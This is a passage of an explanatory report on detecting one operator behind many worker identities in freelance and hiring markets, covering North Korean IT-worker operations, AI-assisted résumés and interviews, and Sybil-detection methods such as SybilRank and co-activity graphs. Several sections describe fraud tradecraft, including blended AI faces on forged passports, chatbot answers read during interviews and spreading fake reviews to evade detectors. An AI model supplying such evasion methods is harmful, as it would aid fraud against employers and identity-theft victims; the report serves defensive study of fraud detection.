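# Detecting one operator behind many AI-assisted worker identities in labor markets

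## What it means for one operator to run many worker identities

Online labor markets connect clients with workers they will probably never meet. On Freelancer.com, one of the largest, a client posts a job, workers reply with a price and a short written proposal, and the site ranks the bids by the number and strength of each worker's past reviews. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) counted 5.8 million bids on web-programming and internet-marketing jobs over 240 days of 2023, an average of 50.8 per job. With so many bids, the client looks at only a few, messages one or two workers, and hires.

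Suppose a client wants a small web shop built and receives fifty bids, and the five that stand out all come from one operator using five names and five photographs. The prices differ, the workers seem to live in different countries, and one writes stiffly while another is chatty. The client compares them, feels reasonably well informed about the going rate, and hires the second cheapest. But the operator set all five prices, and so determined what the client takes to be the going rate. If the work turns out badly and the client goes back to the shortlist for a replacement, the client will hire the same person again.

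An *operator* is the person or team that actually controls a set of accounts or AI agents. A *persona* is a worker identity with a name, face, history and writing style, which the operator may have invented, stolen or borrowed. When an operator presents several personas as independent parties, they are also *Sybil identities*, a computer security term that comes from a book about a woman with dissociative identity disorder. A worker who uses one false name and one account has a persona but no Sybil identities.

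An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Its *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who must answer for what it does. The principal is often also the operator, but if a contractor runs a booking agent for a hotel, the hotel is the principal. One principal can have many agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

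### Five situations that look alike

If a site finds two accounts on one laptop, or an employer can never reach a remote worker in the afternoon, there could be several explanations, some of them harmless.

**A freelancer with duplicate accounts.** Upwork, another large freelance site, allows each person one account for life. It says people use extra accounts to hide poor feedback, misrepresent their history and get around rules on contracts and payments. Some freelancers also open a client account to hire themselves and leave a good review, which Upwork calls "feedback building". Clients then choose based on a false record, and one person can take several places on a shortlist, leaving fewer for other workers. The limit on bids is a weaker motive for opening extra accounts than it seems, because five free Freelancer.com accounts have 30 bids a month between them, while a single $4.99 membership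 comes with 50, at the prices Cui and colleagues list.

On sites that pay for very small tasks, the damage is more direct. Several workers often answer the same question, and the site takes the majority answer. An operator who submits the same careless answer from several accounts can win the vote, and the site may then reject an independent worker's correct answer. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls this Sybil fraud and separates it from collusion fraud, in which several real workers coordinate. A program that checks only the answers may have trouble telling the two apart.

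When an operator uses stolen identities, each person whose name and documents are used is a victim, and may never have heard of the site. The client has let a stranger into its systems and has the wrong name for them. Any good rating goes to someone who never did the work. If the hidden worker is in a sanctioned country, as in the North Korean remote-work operations, the client may also be paying someone it is legally barred from paying.

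A **rented account** is in the name of a real person, called a *facilitator*, who agreed to lend it to someone else who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in verified accounts on sites that pay people to train AI models. Rates are much higher for workers in Europe and North America, so account owners there keep part of the pay while people in Kenya or India do the tasks. One worker told the reporters that a Canadian owner let him keep half. The client does not know who is handling its data, and honest applicants compete with people the site meant to exclude. The practice also includes families who share an account and some delivery riders who lend theirs free to friends with no legal right to work. Upwork's *Represent yourself authentically* bans all of these arrangements on its site, on the ground that letting others use an account can support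 crime. A single rented account is not a Sybil identity, but a manager who rents many accounts controls a set of Sybil identities. One such manager complained to AlgorithmWatch that the platform had blocked 40 accounts.

One operator may run many workers openly, as a declared agency or team. Under Upwork's *Add or Switch Account Type* rules, one account may hold a freelancer profile, an agency profile and several client profiles. Upwork allows subcontracting on fixed-price contracts generally, but on hourly contracts only through an agency. If a client knows it has hired a team, neither the client nor its rivals are deceived. However, an agency can leave the same technical traces as a fraud, such as one office connection, one bank account and similar phrases in every proposal. The difference is whether the operator disclosed the arrangement, which a device log doesn't show.

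**One person may hold several jobs under their own name**, without any false persona. *How to Spot Polygamous Working* (Kimbell, 2026) reports a British investigator's distinction between ordinary moonlighting and secretly holding several full-time jobs with overlapping hours. The second is a fraud on the employer, who pays for hours nobody works. *Multiple employment fraud* (NHSCFA, 2026), a guide from the counter-fraud authority of Britain's National Health Service, does not cover declared second jobs. Between April 2024 and December 2025, an average of 32.9% of the staff fraud cases reported there each month concerned working elsewhere. This fraud harms the employer and, in a hospital, patients, but it does not involve a rating system. It is also easier to detect than invented personas because there is one real name to search for. *'Polygamous' civil servant worked three full-time government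 jobs at same time* (Markson, 2025) reports that a data-matching exercise across more than 1,100 organisations caught a civil servant with three such jobs.

### Three questions that need different evidence

People who worry about fake workers tend to treat three questions as one: whether AI generated a text or a face, whether a real and unique person is behind an account, and whether several accounts share an operator.

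An investigator can look for signs of AI in the wording of a proposal or the pixels of a photograph, but finding them is weak evidence that one operator runs many worker identities. Cui and colleagues describe current text-detection tools as error-prone, and even a perfect one could not separate these operators from honest workers who use AI. In April 2023, Freelancer.com launched a tool that writes a tailored proposal at one click. Workers used it for 16.8% of all cover letters in the months that followed, mostly with little or no editing, and clients could not see which ones. The share is probably higher now. Upwork also has an assistant that drafts proposals, and its terms since September 2025 permit generative AI but forbid workers to misrepresent its output as their own original work, according to Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* (2025). A client who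 rejects every AI-written bid therefore excludes many honest workers, but not an operator who writes bids without AI.

AI has made good writing less informative. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which also used Freelancer.com data, found that before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 lower bid did. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Clients noticed the change, and Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between tailoring and a reply from the client fell by 52%, while the correlation between reputation scores and replies rose by 22%. That shift is a little worrying because duplicate accounts distort reputation. Reputation was not a great guide to begin with. In Galdin and Silbert's model, everything a client could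 observe about workers besides tailoring, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in their ability.

Verifying that a worker is a real and unique person takes two checks. A passport and a live video call may show that the person exists. To check that the person is unique, the site has to compare them with everyone it has already admitted, since the same person could sign up again with a second email address.

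Nothing inside a single account can show that it shares an operator with another, so an investigator has to compare accounts' devices, payment details, working hours and writing habits. The conclusion that accounts share an operator, called *account linkage*, is inferred from what they have in common. The table includes the five situations plus an honest AI user, and its rows barely differ in the first column.

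| Situation | Is the text or face AI-made? | Is there a real and unique person? | Do the accounts share an operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest worker who drafts with AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duplicate accounts | Perhaps | Real, but not unique | Yes |
| Stolen identities | Perhaps | The person exists but is not there | Yes, if the operator runs several |
| Rented account | Perhaps | Yes on paper, but someone else works | Only if one manager runs several |
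| Declared agency | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, openly |
| Several jobs, own name | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, under one name |

### Why a system cannot simply count people

In *The Sybil Attack* (Microsoft Research, 2002), Douceur proved that computers on a network cannot reliably determine among themselves whether different identities belong to different entities. An *entity* is the actual machine or person, and an *identity* is the name it shows to others. A participant who receives only messages sees only identities. To find out whether two of them belong to separate entities, it can ask a trusted agency, run its own test, or rely on what other participants report. Douceur examines the last two methods in the absence of a trusted agency.

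A test can show that two identities belong to separate entities only if it requires something that one entity could not do alone, so every such test measures resources. A typical test is to find an input whose hash (a scrambled fingerprint that a computer calculates from data) ends in *n* zeros. Finding one takes a number of attempts proportional to 2ⁿ⁻¹, and checking the answer takes one. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass at least ρ times, rounded down to a whole number. For example, someone with twenty times the computing power can pass as twenty people. Making the puzzle harder does not help, because it shuts out the weakest participants first.

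The checker must also test every identity at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzles one after another, each under a new name, without limit. Storage is a partial exception, since a checker can make each identity hold a large unique file and keep asking for pieces of it, but this fills everyone's disk with test data.

Vouching makes things worse. If the system admits any newcomer vouched for by *q* accepted identities, an attacker with enough resources to get *q* identities through the direct test can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even a very weak attacker can get several identities accepted if the honest participants test at different times, because it can show a different identity to each group of *q* testers. With 1,000 honest testers and *q* = 50, that gives 1,000/50 = 20 identities. Douceur concludes that the scheme works only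 if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at once, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of bad participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic at scale.

A labor platform, unlike the systems in Douceur's proof, is a central authority that can demand a passport. The proof therefore does not show that platforms must fail, but it does show what happens when a platform makes little use of its authority. An email address, a phone number and a small fee are all resource tests, and anyone who can supply forty of each can pose as forty workers. A tailored proposal used to be a largely unintended resource test because it took time to write, but an operator using AI can now write proposals for many more personas in the same hours. An identity certificate ties an account to a person but does not show who does the work, so a rented account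 can pass. Open markets for AI agents are closer to Douceur's setting. Reid and colleagues find that these markets may have no party with the standing to issue identities.

### How to score a detector

Any tool that links accounts will make mistakes. For example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts belong to operators who secretly run several, and a detector flags 60 accounts. If 40 of those flags are correct, the detector has wrongly flagged 20 accounts and missed 10 of the 50.

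- *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to such operators: 40/60, or 67%.
- *Recall* is the share of the operators' accounts that the detector finds: 40/50, or 80%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags: 20/950, or about 2.1%.

A vendor would probably advertise the 2.1% false-positive rate. A worker who has just lost an account should care more that only 67% of flags are correct, which means that one in three is a mistake. So many flags can be wrong despite the low false-positive rate because honest accounts far outnumber the rest. Some detectors score pairs of accounts instead, so their false-positive rate is a share of the honest pairs.

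### Four answers

Defenders have proposed four main approaches: linking accounts by what they share, verifying that each account belongs to a different person, limiting what an extra identity can gain, and binding every AI agent to a principal. Reid and colleagues list versions of linking, verifying and binding as controls for AI agents. Verification and binding require an authority that people trust with identities, linking requires data about workers' behaviour, and limiting gains may require neither. Their errors also harm different people: linking can punish honest workers who resemble each other, verification can exclude those without the right documents, and limits on new identities can hold back genuine newcomers. Advocates disagree about how well each approach works when a real person willingly lends a name, and about whether one operator running many identities matters if the extra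 ones bring no advantage.

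## How documented operations run many personas in remote work

Much of what outsiders know about running many worker personas comes from North Korean operations. The country is under heavy sanctions, and its government raises money by having people get remote jobs abroad, mostly in software, under false names. Conant and Tilley (2025) report in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* that it has sent thousands of people to neighbouring countries for this work. Investigators have read the operators' spreadsheets, chat logs and source code, so their methods are unusually well known, though they are not typical of everyone with a second freelance account.

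### Four operations that kept files on GitLab

In February 2026 GitLab, a company that hosts programmers' code, published case studies of four North Korean operations. It had been searching for accounts that spread malware to software developers, and banned 131 of them in 2025. Information from these accounts sometimes led GitLab to private projects where operators kept their business records.

In the largest operation, a small team working through ten accounts wrote software to produce personas in bulk. The software collected photographs from social media and AI image generators, blended the faces with a commercial face-swapping service, and put the results on forged passports. It then opened email and professional-networking accounts, messaged potential clients, and tracked which accounts and scripts worked. The team used AI mostly for the pictures. GitLab describes no automation of the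 programming that clients paid for, so people presumably did it.

GitLab's figures come from a copy of the team's database that a team member uploaded by mistake in September 2024. The team had encrypted some fields but left the key in its code. The database held 135 personas and more than 73,000 sales leads. Serbia was the personas' most common claimed home. The database also showed that the team had passed just over 40% of the identity checks it attempted. Work on the software sped up sharply after that date, so the team may later have had far more personas.

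The same team wrote a tool that copied clients' code to its own storage and sent changes back under the right persona's name. The team used it on at least 48 private codebases. GitLab thinks the tool was partly meant to prevent submitting work under the wrong identity, a risk for anyone managing dozens of personas.

Another operator ran at least 21 personas alone and kept a folder for each with identity documents, a résumé, a signature and payment card details. The operator used stolen or shared identities from five countries to sell contract programming. GitLab reports photo editing in this case but no automation or generative AI. It doesn't say how many of the 21 personas were active at once during the project, which spans almost four years.

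For five of eight American identities, this operator edited their own face into the stolen documents. A client would normally see only one of those documents and have nothing to compare it with. A platform that held all five could in principle notice that they showed the same person.

The best financial records come from a cell of eight people, probably in Beijing, who built websites and mobile apps for freelance clients. The manager kept more than 120 spreadsheets, presentations and documents on each member's income and targets. From the start of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025 the cell took in $1.64 million, against a target of $1.88 million. GitLab puts the average at about $117,000 a quarter, or $14,000 for each member apart from the manager. (Dividing the total by all fifteen quarters gives about $109,000, so GitLab may have left one out.)

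This cell used old-fashioned methods, and GitLab doesn't mention automation or AI in describing them. Each member had two to four contacts abroad, almost certainly including facilitators. The notes on each project included samples of the persona's writing and remarks on the facilitator's temperament, so that a colleague could take over if necessary. Earnings were highest in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and lowest in the third quarter of 2025. GitLab suggests that growing public awareness may explain the decline. Judging by these earnings, AI does not appear to have transformed the cell's business, though a single cell is limited evidence.

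An operator in Moscow kept only a few personas and put more effort into each. After some years of freelancing, the operator began applying for full-time jobs in the United States and Britain in 2025, using AI headshot services to turn their own photographs into professional portraits. GitLab mentions no other automation. By mid-2025 they had a job at a small American technology agency, and they later got contracts with five other organisations. The number of personas is a poor measure of the damage, since a few were enough to get work at six organisations.

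GitLab found the Moscow project within a week of its creation. The project contained the original photographs, and location data in the files pointed to a district in central Moscow.

In all four cases, GitLab worked mainly from files the operators had stored on its servers, which clients and employers can't see. Judging profiles contributed very little. GitLab advises being highly suspicious of applications with dead links to profiles or code portfolios, which is the closest its advice comes to a profile check. Sites keep deleting fake accounts, which leaves gaps in a persona's history.

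### How one cell turned 166,893 applications into 76 offers

Nisos (2026), a firm that investigates job applicants and staff for employers, describes a suspected North Korean worker who applied for a job at Nisos in June 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, the résumé matched the job advert almost word for word and listed tools that did not exist when the applicant claimed to have used them. During the interviews, the applicant's eyes moved as if the applicant were reading. When the interviewers asked how a recent hurricane, which they had invented, had affected the applicant's home in Florida, the applicant described minor rain and wind.

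Unlike GitLab's investigation, this one started with someone judging an applicant, but the people judging were specialists who already knew what to look for. Many honest applicants now also send résumés that echo the advert, because AI tools write them that way.

Working with law enforcement, Nisos used the applicant as an unwitting source for several months, according to its *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* (DPRK stands for North Korea's official name). Nisos published the full findings in June 2026 in *People, Process, Personas*. The cell had 22 workers who each ran one to four personas, with team leads, a manager and an administrator above them. They talked on a chat server and tracked their results on a shared dashboard.

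Lagonsin (2026), in *North Korea IT fraud cell flooded US firms with 167,000 bids*, reports that the cell sent at least 166,893 applications in roughly nine months, which led to more than 21,645 interviews and 76 offers. About 13% of applications got an interview. The cell received one offer for about every 285 interviews (0.35%), or every 2,200 applications (0.05%). Nisos mistakenly gives 0.35% as the share of applications that ended in an offer.

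The average worker sent about 28 applications a day, which would be very hard without the résumé generators the cell used. That worker would also have had more than three interviews a day, weekends included, so the interview count may well include short screening calls. More than 99.9% of applications failed, but the average worker still received three or four offers. Rejecting nearly every false application doesn't make an employer very safe if the next thousand take almost no effort to send.

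Once a persona had a job, the cell could do the work in three ways. A facilitator in the United States could appear as the employee while a cell member did the work, with the pay probably split in half. A cell member could also appear as the employee and do the work, or appear on calls and pass the coding to an outside contractor.

Cell members gave references for each other's personas, and some personas served as references and emergency contacts for several others. An employer would see nothing odd in a single file, but a recruitment firm with ten of them might see the same names recurring.

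Conant and Tilley at Okta, which sells login and identity software, have a broader but vaguer sample. They tracked more than 130 identities and linked them to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies up to mid-2025. Half the companies were outside the technology industry, and 27% were outside the United States. At most 10% of the candidates got a follow-up interview.

The two samples are hard to reconcile. Okta's averages about 50 interviews per identity. The cell that Nisos watched had at most 88 personas by its own description, yet it had more than three times as many interviews in under a year. Either operations differ greatly or the two companies count different things as interviews. Okta reasonably withholds its method to avoid warning the operators, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

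*Okta warns of North Korean fraud in remote tech hiring* (Salivio, 2026) summarises Okta's later close examination of two personas. One operator claimed a real person's LinkedIn profile, with close to 200 connections, and changed the persona's name to match it. An employer who inspected the profile would have found nothing wrong, because it was genuine. The other persona had hundreds of interviews in a little over a year and almost certainly got a job. Its public page on GitHub, another code-hosting site, showed thousands of contributions going back to 2011, but GitHub's own data showed that the account was created in December 2024.

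### What AI changes at each stage

Operators use chatbots for their daily tasks, so companies that make AI models see a different part of these operations. Chatbots have probably changed job applications the most. OpenAI's February report, *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), describes how the company banned dozens of accounts whose users had written résumés and cover letters for particular jobs and created extra personas to act as referees.

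OpenAI's second report titled *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes operators who, by June, were trying to generate résumés automatically from job descriptions and persona profiles. Even with this automation, they also seemed to be hiring contractors, some apparently in Africa, to complete applications.

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes a North Korean group that used AI to list names suited to a nationality and to extract the required skills from job adverts. The group sometimes gave several personas slight variations of the same AI-generated portrait, which is a little surprising because generating a new face takes almost no effort.

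Nisos' *DPRK IT Worker Tradecraft Between 2022 and 2025* describes a shift from cartoon profile pictures in 2022 to faces pasted onto stock photographs in 2023 and AI-blended images from 2024. The pictures improved, but operators still reused résumé passages and GitHub accounts across personas. When an employer fired a persona or a site removed it, the worker quickly switched to another and continued the same work.

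In interviews, a person appears on camera and AI mostly supplies the answers. Members of the cell that Nisos watched read chatbot answers from a transparent window on the screen while seeming to look at the interviewer. In other interviews, a facilitator appeared on camera while a cell member supplied the technical answers. Microsoft has also seen workers use software to disguise their accents.

Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* also describes practice interviews in which an AI tool critiques the candidate's answers and lighting. Okta could see only that facilitators logged in to such services, so part of its account of what they did there is a guess. Whatever help AI gives, more than 99% of interviews in the cell Nisos described led to no offer.

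Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) makes the strongest claim about **daily work**. Around 80% of the North Korean operators' use of its model, Claude, was consistent with already having a job. Programming the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of activity, and interview preparation 10%. Anthropic concludes that these operators keep their jobs even though they cannot write basic code or professional messages without AI. If so, North Korea no longer has to train such workers for years, which was an important limit on the scheme.

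The evidence that these workers depend on AI is weaker than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic sees only what people ask its model to do, and a capable programmer who hands over the dull parts can look much like one who can't do the work alone. Some of the questions it reconstructs do point to real gaps in knowledge, such as one about what a smiley face means. But the cell in Beijing had its best months before AI models like this were available.

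Claims that AI helps one operator **hold several jobs at once** go furthest beyond the data. Anthropic infers from the kind of help operators asked for that each can now "likely" keep multiple positions that would have been impossible without AI. Okta saw facilitators log in to services that gather many personas' messages in one window and can translate and summarise them, which would certainly help. But neither company counts jobs per person before and after AI, and the AI-heavy cell that Nisos watched had no more than four personas per worker.

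Much higher ratios of personas to operators are possible in other kinds of business. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial app studio that filled its dating apps with AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of them talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio used roughly one real person for every three AI personas, mainly to reassure suspicious users through live video calls and social media follows. Employers are harder to satisfy than dating app users because code has to work, but both kinds of operation need real people to appear on live video.

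In March 2026, Microsoft had seen only early experiments with AI agents among the groups it follows, and thought unreliability and the risk of exposure were limiting their use. That may already be out of date, since by September Anthropic reported that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it described. If operators use agents in the same way for paid programming, one person could do the daily work of many more personas, and live interviews and meetings would become the main limit on how many one person could run.

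Using an AI company's models also exposes operators. OpenAI points out that because these operators used its models at every step, it could see their whole workflow and share it with other companies. Operators can avoid this exposure by running a model on their own computers, which leaves no record with an AI company.

### How much the evidence can support

Anthropic cites FBI assessments that put total revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while Conant and Tilley write of tens of millions without giving a period. A rough check using the Beijing cell's accounts suggests the FBI's figure is at least plausible. The cell earned about $437,000 a year, so reaching $200 million would take around 460 cells of that size, or some 3,700 people. That fits with a workforce in the thousands, and people with full-time salaries would probably bring in more than freelancers.

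Law enforcement cases show that the scheme is large, but they don't establish its full size. *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (Park, 2026) reports that American authorities searched more than 40 sites in Texas suspected of hosting company laptops for remote workers. They seized about 187 laptops and other devices in a case involving more than 70 companies. That same month, October 2026, South Korean police disclosed their first case of a suspected North Korean worker at a domestic company. *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale* (Collier, 2025) had already found more activity in Europe. Some of this growth may come from police looking harder after 11 countries issued a joint warning in July 2026.

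North Korean cases dominate partly because governments want to stop money from reaching a weapons programme, and partly because investigators recognise new cases by their resemblance to earlier ones. OpenAI could not determine its operators' location or nationality, and connected them to North Korea because their behaviour resembled earlier reports. Okta admits that North Korean workers look superficially like other people who secretly hold several jobs, and relies on technical traces, behaviour and employers' reports to separate them. This is a sensible way to find more of a known group, but it may miss operators with different habits and mislabel others whose habits are similar.

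Many of the sources also sell related products or services. Nisos offers applicant screening, Okta sells identity verification and Microsoft sells security software. This is a reason to be careful with totals that nobody else can check and with advice that recommends buying a product. Their findings can still be true, and GitLab's leaked database is good evidence regardless of who publishes it.

AI companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. The contents list of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes romance scams and covert influence campaigns but no employment scheme. This does not show that operators had stopped using OpenAI's models for job fraud.

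These investigations provide little data on ordinary commercial operators. The manager who complained to AlgorithmWatch about 40 blocked accounts was also running a business, and a freelance site might find his accounts hard to distinguish from those of a North Korean cell. The investigations don't show how many such managers there are for every cell. To estimate that, a site would have to publish how many accounts it closes for duplication, how many separate operators it traces them to, and how many it restores on appeal.

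## The case for linking accounts by their behaviour

GitLab could connect 21 personas to one person because it saw all of them together, while a client would have seen only one. For this reason, people who work on platform integrity (keeping fake accounts off large sites) put less weight on judging profiles one at a time. They argue that an operator can perfect one persona but can hardly keep twenty separate. All twenty share the operator's waking hours, and usually also computers, bank accounts, old code and reasons for bidding on a job. The operator could buy each persona its own computer, bank account and code, but would then lose most of the savings that made twenty personas worth running.

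An operator's opportunities to slip also grow faster than the number of personas, because any two personas can share a detail that links them. Four personas make 6 pairs, and twenty make 190. If each pair independently has a 2% chance of visibly sharing such a detail, an operator with four personas has an 11% chance of at least one slip, and an operator with twenty has a 98% chance. Real slips aren't independent, since one reused bank account can expose ten personas at once. Still, this argument for linking accounts seems strong for large operators and much weaker for small ones.

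### Following trust through a network

The oldest methods look for accounts that few honest people trust. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) is designed for networks with no central authority, the setting of Douceur's proof. It starts from a map of who trusts whom, in which each identity is a node and an edge joins two people who know each other well, such as colleagues or relatives. An attacker can easily create a million Sybil identities and connect them to each other. Connecting a Sybil identity to an honest participant is harder, because each such edge, called an *attack edge*, requires fooling someone.

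A random walk starts at an honest node and moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at every step. If there are *g* attack edges and *n* honest nodes, a walk of *l* steps has at most a *gl/n* chance of crossing into the Sybil identities. In a network with a million honest nodes and 100 attack edges, that chance is at most 0.2% for a walk of 20 steps and at most 20% for a walk of 2,000.

SybilGuard uses these walks to decide whether one participant should accept another. Both send out walks, about 2,000 steps long in a network of a million, and the first participant accepts the second if enough of the walks meet. Walks from two honest people almost always do. A walk from a Sybil identity can reach the honest side only through an attack edge. Each node fixes its directions in advance, so all walks that arrive by one edge take the same edge out. All walks through an attack edge therefore merge into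 one path, and each step of that path has room for only one identity. This limits the attacker to roughly 2,000 accepted Sybil identities per attack edge, however many they create.

*SybilLimit* reduced the number of fake identities an attacker can gain per person fooled to about ten. To outnumber a million honest participants, an attacker would have to fool nearly 100,000 people, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. Both guarantees assume that the honest network is *fast mixing*, meaning that where a short random walk ends depends very little on where it began. *SybilLimit* reported that three real networks mixed well within 10 to 20 steps, though later measurements showed slower mixing in some others.

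A company that has the full map of connections between its accounts can use a simpler method. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012) describe one, a program called SybilRank, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. Staff choose some accounts they have checked by hand, and the program divides a fixed amount of trust among them. In each round, it splits every account's trust equally among that account's neighbours. It stops after a number of rounds proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the number of accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of connections and ranks all accounts by the result. Staff inspect the lowest-ranked accounts first and work upwards.

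In a small example, Cao and colleagues place 648 units of trust on two of five honest accounts, which are connected to four Sybil identities. After four rounds, the honest accounts hold 550 units and the Sybil identities hold 98. The program must stop early because otherwise every account would end up with 27 units per connection, making the ranking useless. When attackers place their attack edges at random in a fast-mixing network, the number of Sybil identities that outrank honest accounts is at most proportional to log *n* per attack edge.

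Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, tried SybilRank on a snapshot of its 11 million users from August 2011. When its staff had inspected accounts reported by users, only about 5% were fake. All 2,000 accounts they inspected at the bottom of SybilRank's list were fake. Samples from further up suggested that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake, after which the share dropped to about 50% and then 10%. Cao and colleagues estimate that checking those 200,000 accounts would take 570 hours and find about 180,000 fakes, while finding as many through user reports would take 10,300 hours.

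The trial is good evidence on precision, but outsiders can't calculate the recall because Tuenti kept the total number of fakes confidential. The team also excluded very recent accounts, since honest newcomers have few connections and would have ranked low. A freelance site would struggle to do the same, because it has to decide about new accounts before clients hire them.

Other real Sybil identities fit the theory badly. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied about 660,000 Sybil identities that Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users, had banned. The paper gives both 70% and 80% as the share with no connection to any other Sybil identity. The largest connected group had 63,541 members, with 134,941 internal edges and 9.8 million attack edges (links to real users). Attack edges outnumbered internal ones in every group.

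Even the links between Sybil accounts seem to have been accidental. They appeared at random points in an account's life, whereas an operator building a cluster on purpose would probably have made them first. Operators used software that looked for popular users to befriend, and some of those it found were other Sybil accounts.

Cao and colleagues respond that Tuenti admitted people only by invitation, so every fake account was connected to at least the person who invited it. They add that SybilRank requires attack edges to be scarce but depends little on whether fake accounts cluster. But attack edges were not scarce on Renren, where the largest group had about 155 per member.

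Renren had more success with simple measures of behaviour. Users accepted 79% of friend requests from ordinary users, but only 26% of those from Sybil identities. Sybil identities also sent many more requests, and their friends rarely knew each other. In a test on 1,000 accounts of each kind, a detector with thresholds for these three measures classified about 99% correctly. Renren then used a version of it to ban around 100,000 accounts in six months.

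Later systems combine the map with behaviour. Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes, and Boshmaf (2016) reports that it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a system, tested at Facebook, that uses a new account's friend requests and the recipients' responses. It performs well after a few requests, so a freelance site might adapt it to use a new worker's bids and the clients' replies. A reply would be weaker evidence than an accepted friend request, though, because clients expect to hear from strangers.

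### What graph a labor market has

Freelancers don't list their friends on a job site, so the site has no direct equivalent of these maps. The nearest thing is probably a network of completed contracts, with an edge linking each worker to every client who paid them. SybilGuard's edges stand for strong trust between people who know each other, but a labor market exists to let strangers hire each other. Every job that a false persona wins from an honest client is an attack edge, and a successful operator could have hundreds. An honest newcomer has no edges and would rank at the bottom, alongside false personas that have won no work. Operators can also use client accounts to hire their own personas, as in the "feedback building" that Upwork bans.

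SybilRank also doesn't fit the problem because it estimates whether an account is fake, and a list of fake accounts doesn't show which of them share an operator. A rented account with a real owner might not look fake.

For sites without strong social ties, Hernandez, Rahman and colleagues, in *Fraud De-Anonymization For Fun and Profit*, replace the map of trust with a *co-activity graph*, in which each node is an account and each edge is weighted by how many things two accounts did in common. A connection to an honest person counts in an account's favour on a trust map, but an unusually heavy edge in a co-activity graph is a reason to suspect that two accounts share an operator. Labor sites have plenty of data for such a graph because they record every bid, contract, login and payment.

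### Accounts that keep doing the same things

Social media companies look for co-activity, meaning accounts that take the same actions, to detect *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, in which accounts act together while hiding that they are connected. The analysis starts with a table with a row for each account and a column for each action, such as bidding on a particular job or logging in from a particular device. Two accounts that took the same actions are then joined by an edge in a graph.

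Some columns matter much more than others. If half the workers on a site use the same web browser, sharing it tells us almost nothing, but sharing a bank account that only two workers use is very informative. A common solution is to weight each action by ln(N/n), where N is the total number of accounts and n is the number that performed the action. On a site with 10,000 workers, the browser gets a weight of ln(10,000/5,000), or 0.7, and the bank account gets ln(10,000/2), or 8.5.

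The analyst must then estimate how much overlap would arise by chance. Suppose clients post 10,000 jobs in a month and two workers each bid on 100 of them. If both chose at random, they would bid on about one job in common (100 × 100/10,000), so an overlap of twelve would be very suspicious. But if both only build online shops, and clients posted 500 such jobs that month, they would overlap on about 20 by chance (100 × 100/500), and twelve would be unremarkable. Getting this baseline wrong is probably the easiest way to falsely accuse honest specialists.

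Finally, the analyst drops the weak edges and looks for groups of accounts that remain densely connected. *Towards De-Anonymization of Google Play Search Rank Fraud* (Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues) describes several similar systems. CopyCatch searched for fake page likes on Facebook by looking for *lockstep* behaviour, where a group of accounts acts on the same pages at nearly the same times. SynchroTrap used similar patterns to group malicious Facebook accounts. FRAUDAR targeted operators who had learned to hide by also reviewing popular products. It scores groups of accounts and products by how suspicious they are and searches step by step for the highest score. Reviewing popular products does little to hide a group if those products count for little in the score. Pacheco and colleagues applied the same general method to social media posts, building similarity networks from shared hashtags,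 images and other traces.

Operators can change the timing of reviews more easily than the rest of this evidence. Rahman and colleagues examined 3,369 cases in which a known seller of fake reviews had promoted a particular app. Only 1.6% of these cases were bursts of 18 or more reviews a day over one or two days. In a quarter of the cases, the reviews were spread over 250 to 887 days, mostly at one to three per active day. Spreading reviews out defeats a detector that looks for bursts, but the accounts have still reviewed the same apps.

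Operators can also hide paid work among genuine activity. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter*, studied this on Dianping, a Chinese site for reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Campaign leaders there recruited *elite Sybil* accounts, which had high ratings and mostly posted ordinary reviews. Some of these accounts belonged to real users who took occasional paid work. In those cases, the leader is an operator and the account owners are facilitators. A fake review from an account with five or six stars paid $5.98, about twenty times the rate for a beginner's account.

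In Zheng and colleagues' method, two reviews match if they concern the same business, appear close together in time, and both give one star or both give five. The similarity of two accounts is the share of their combined reviews that have a match. If two accounts each post ten reviews and eight from each match, their similarity is 16/20, or 0.8. If each then adds 90 honest restaurant reviews, their similarity drops to 16/200, or 0.08, which is how elite accounts escape the clustering.

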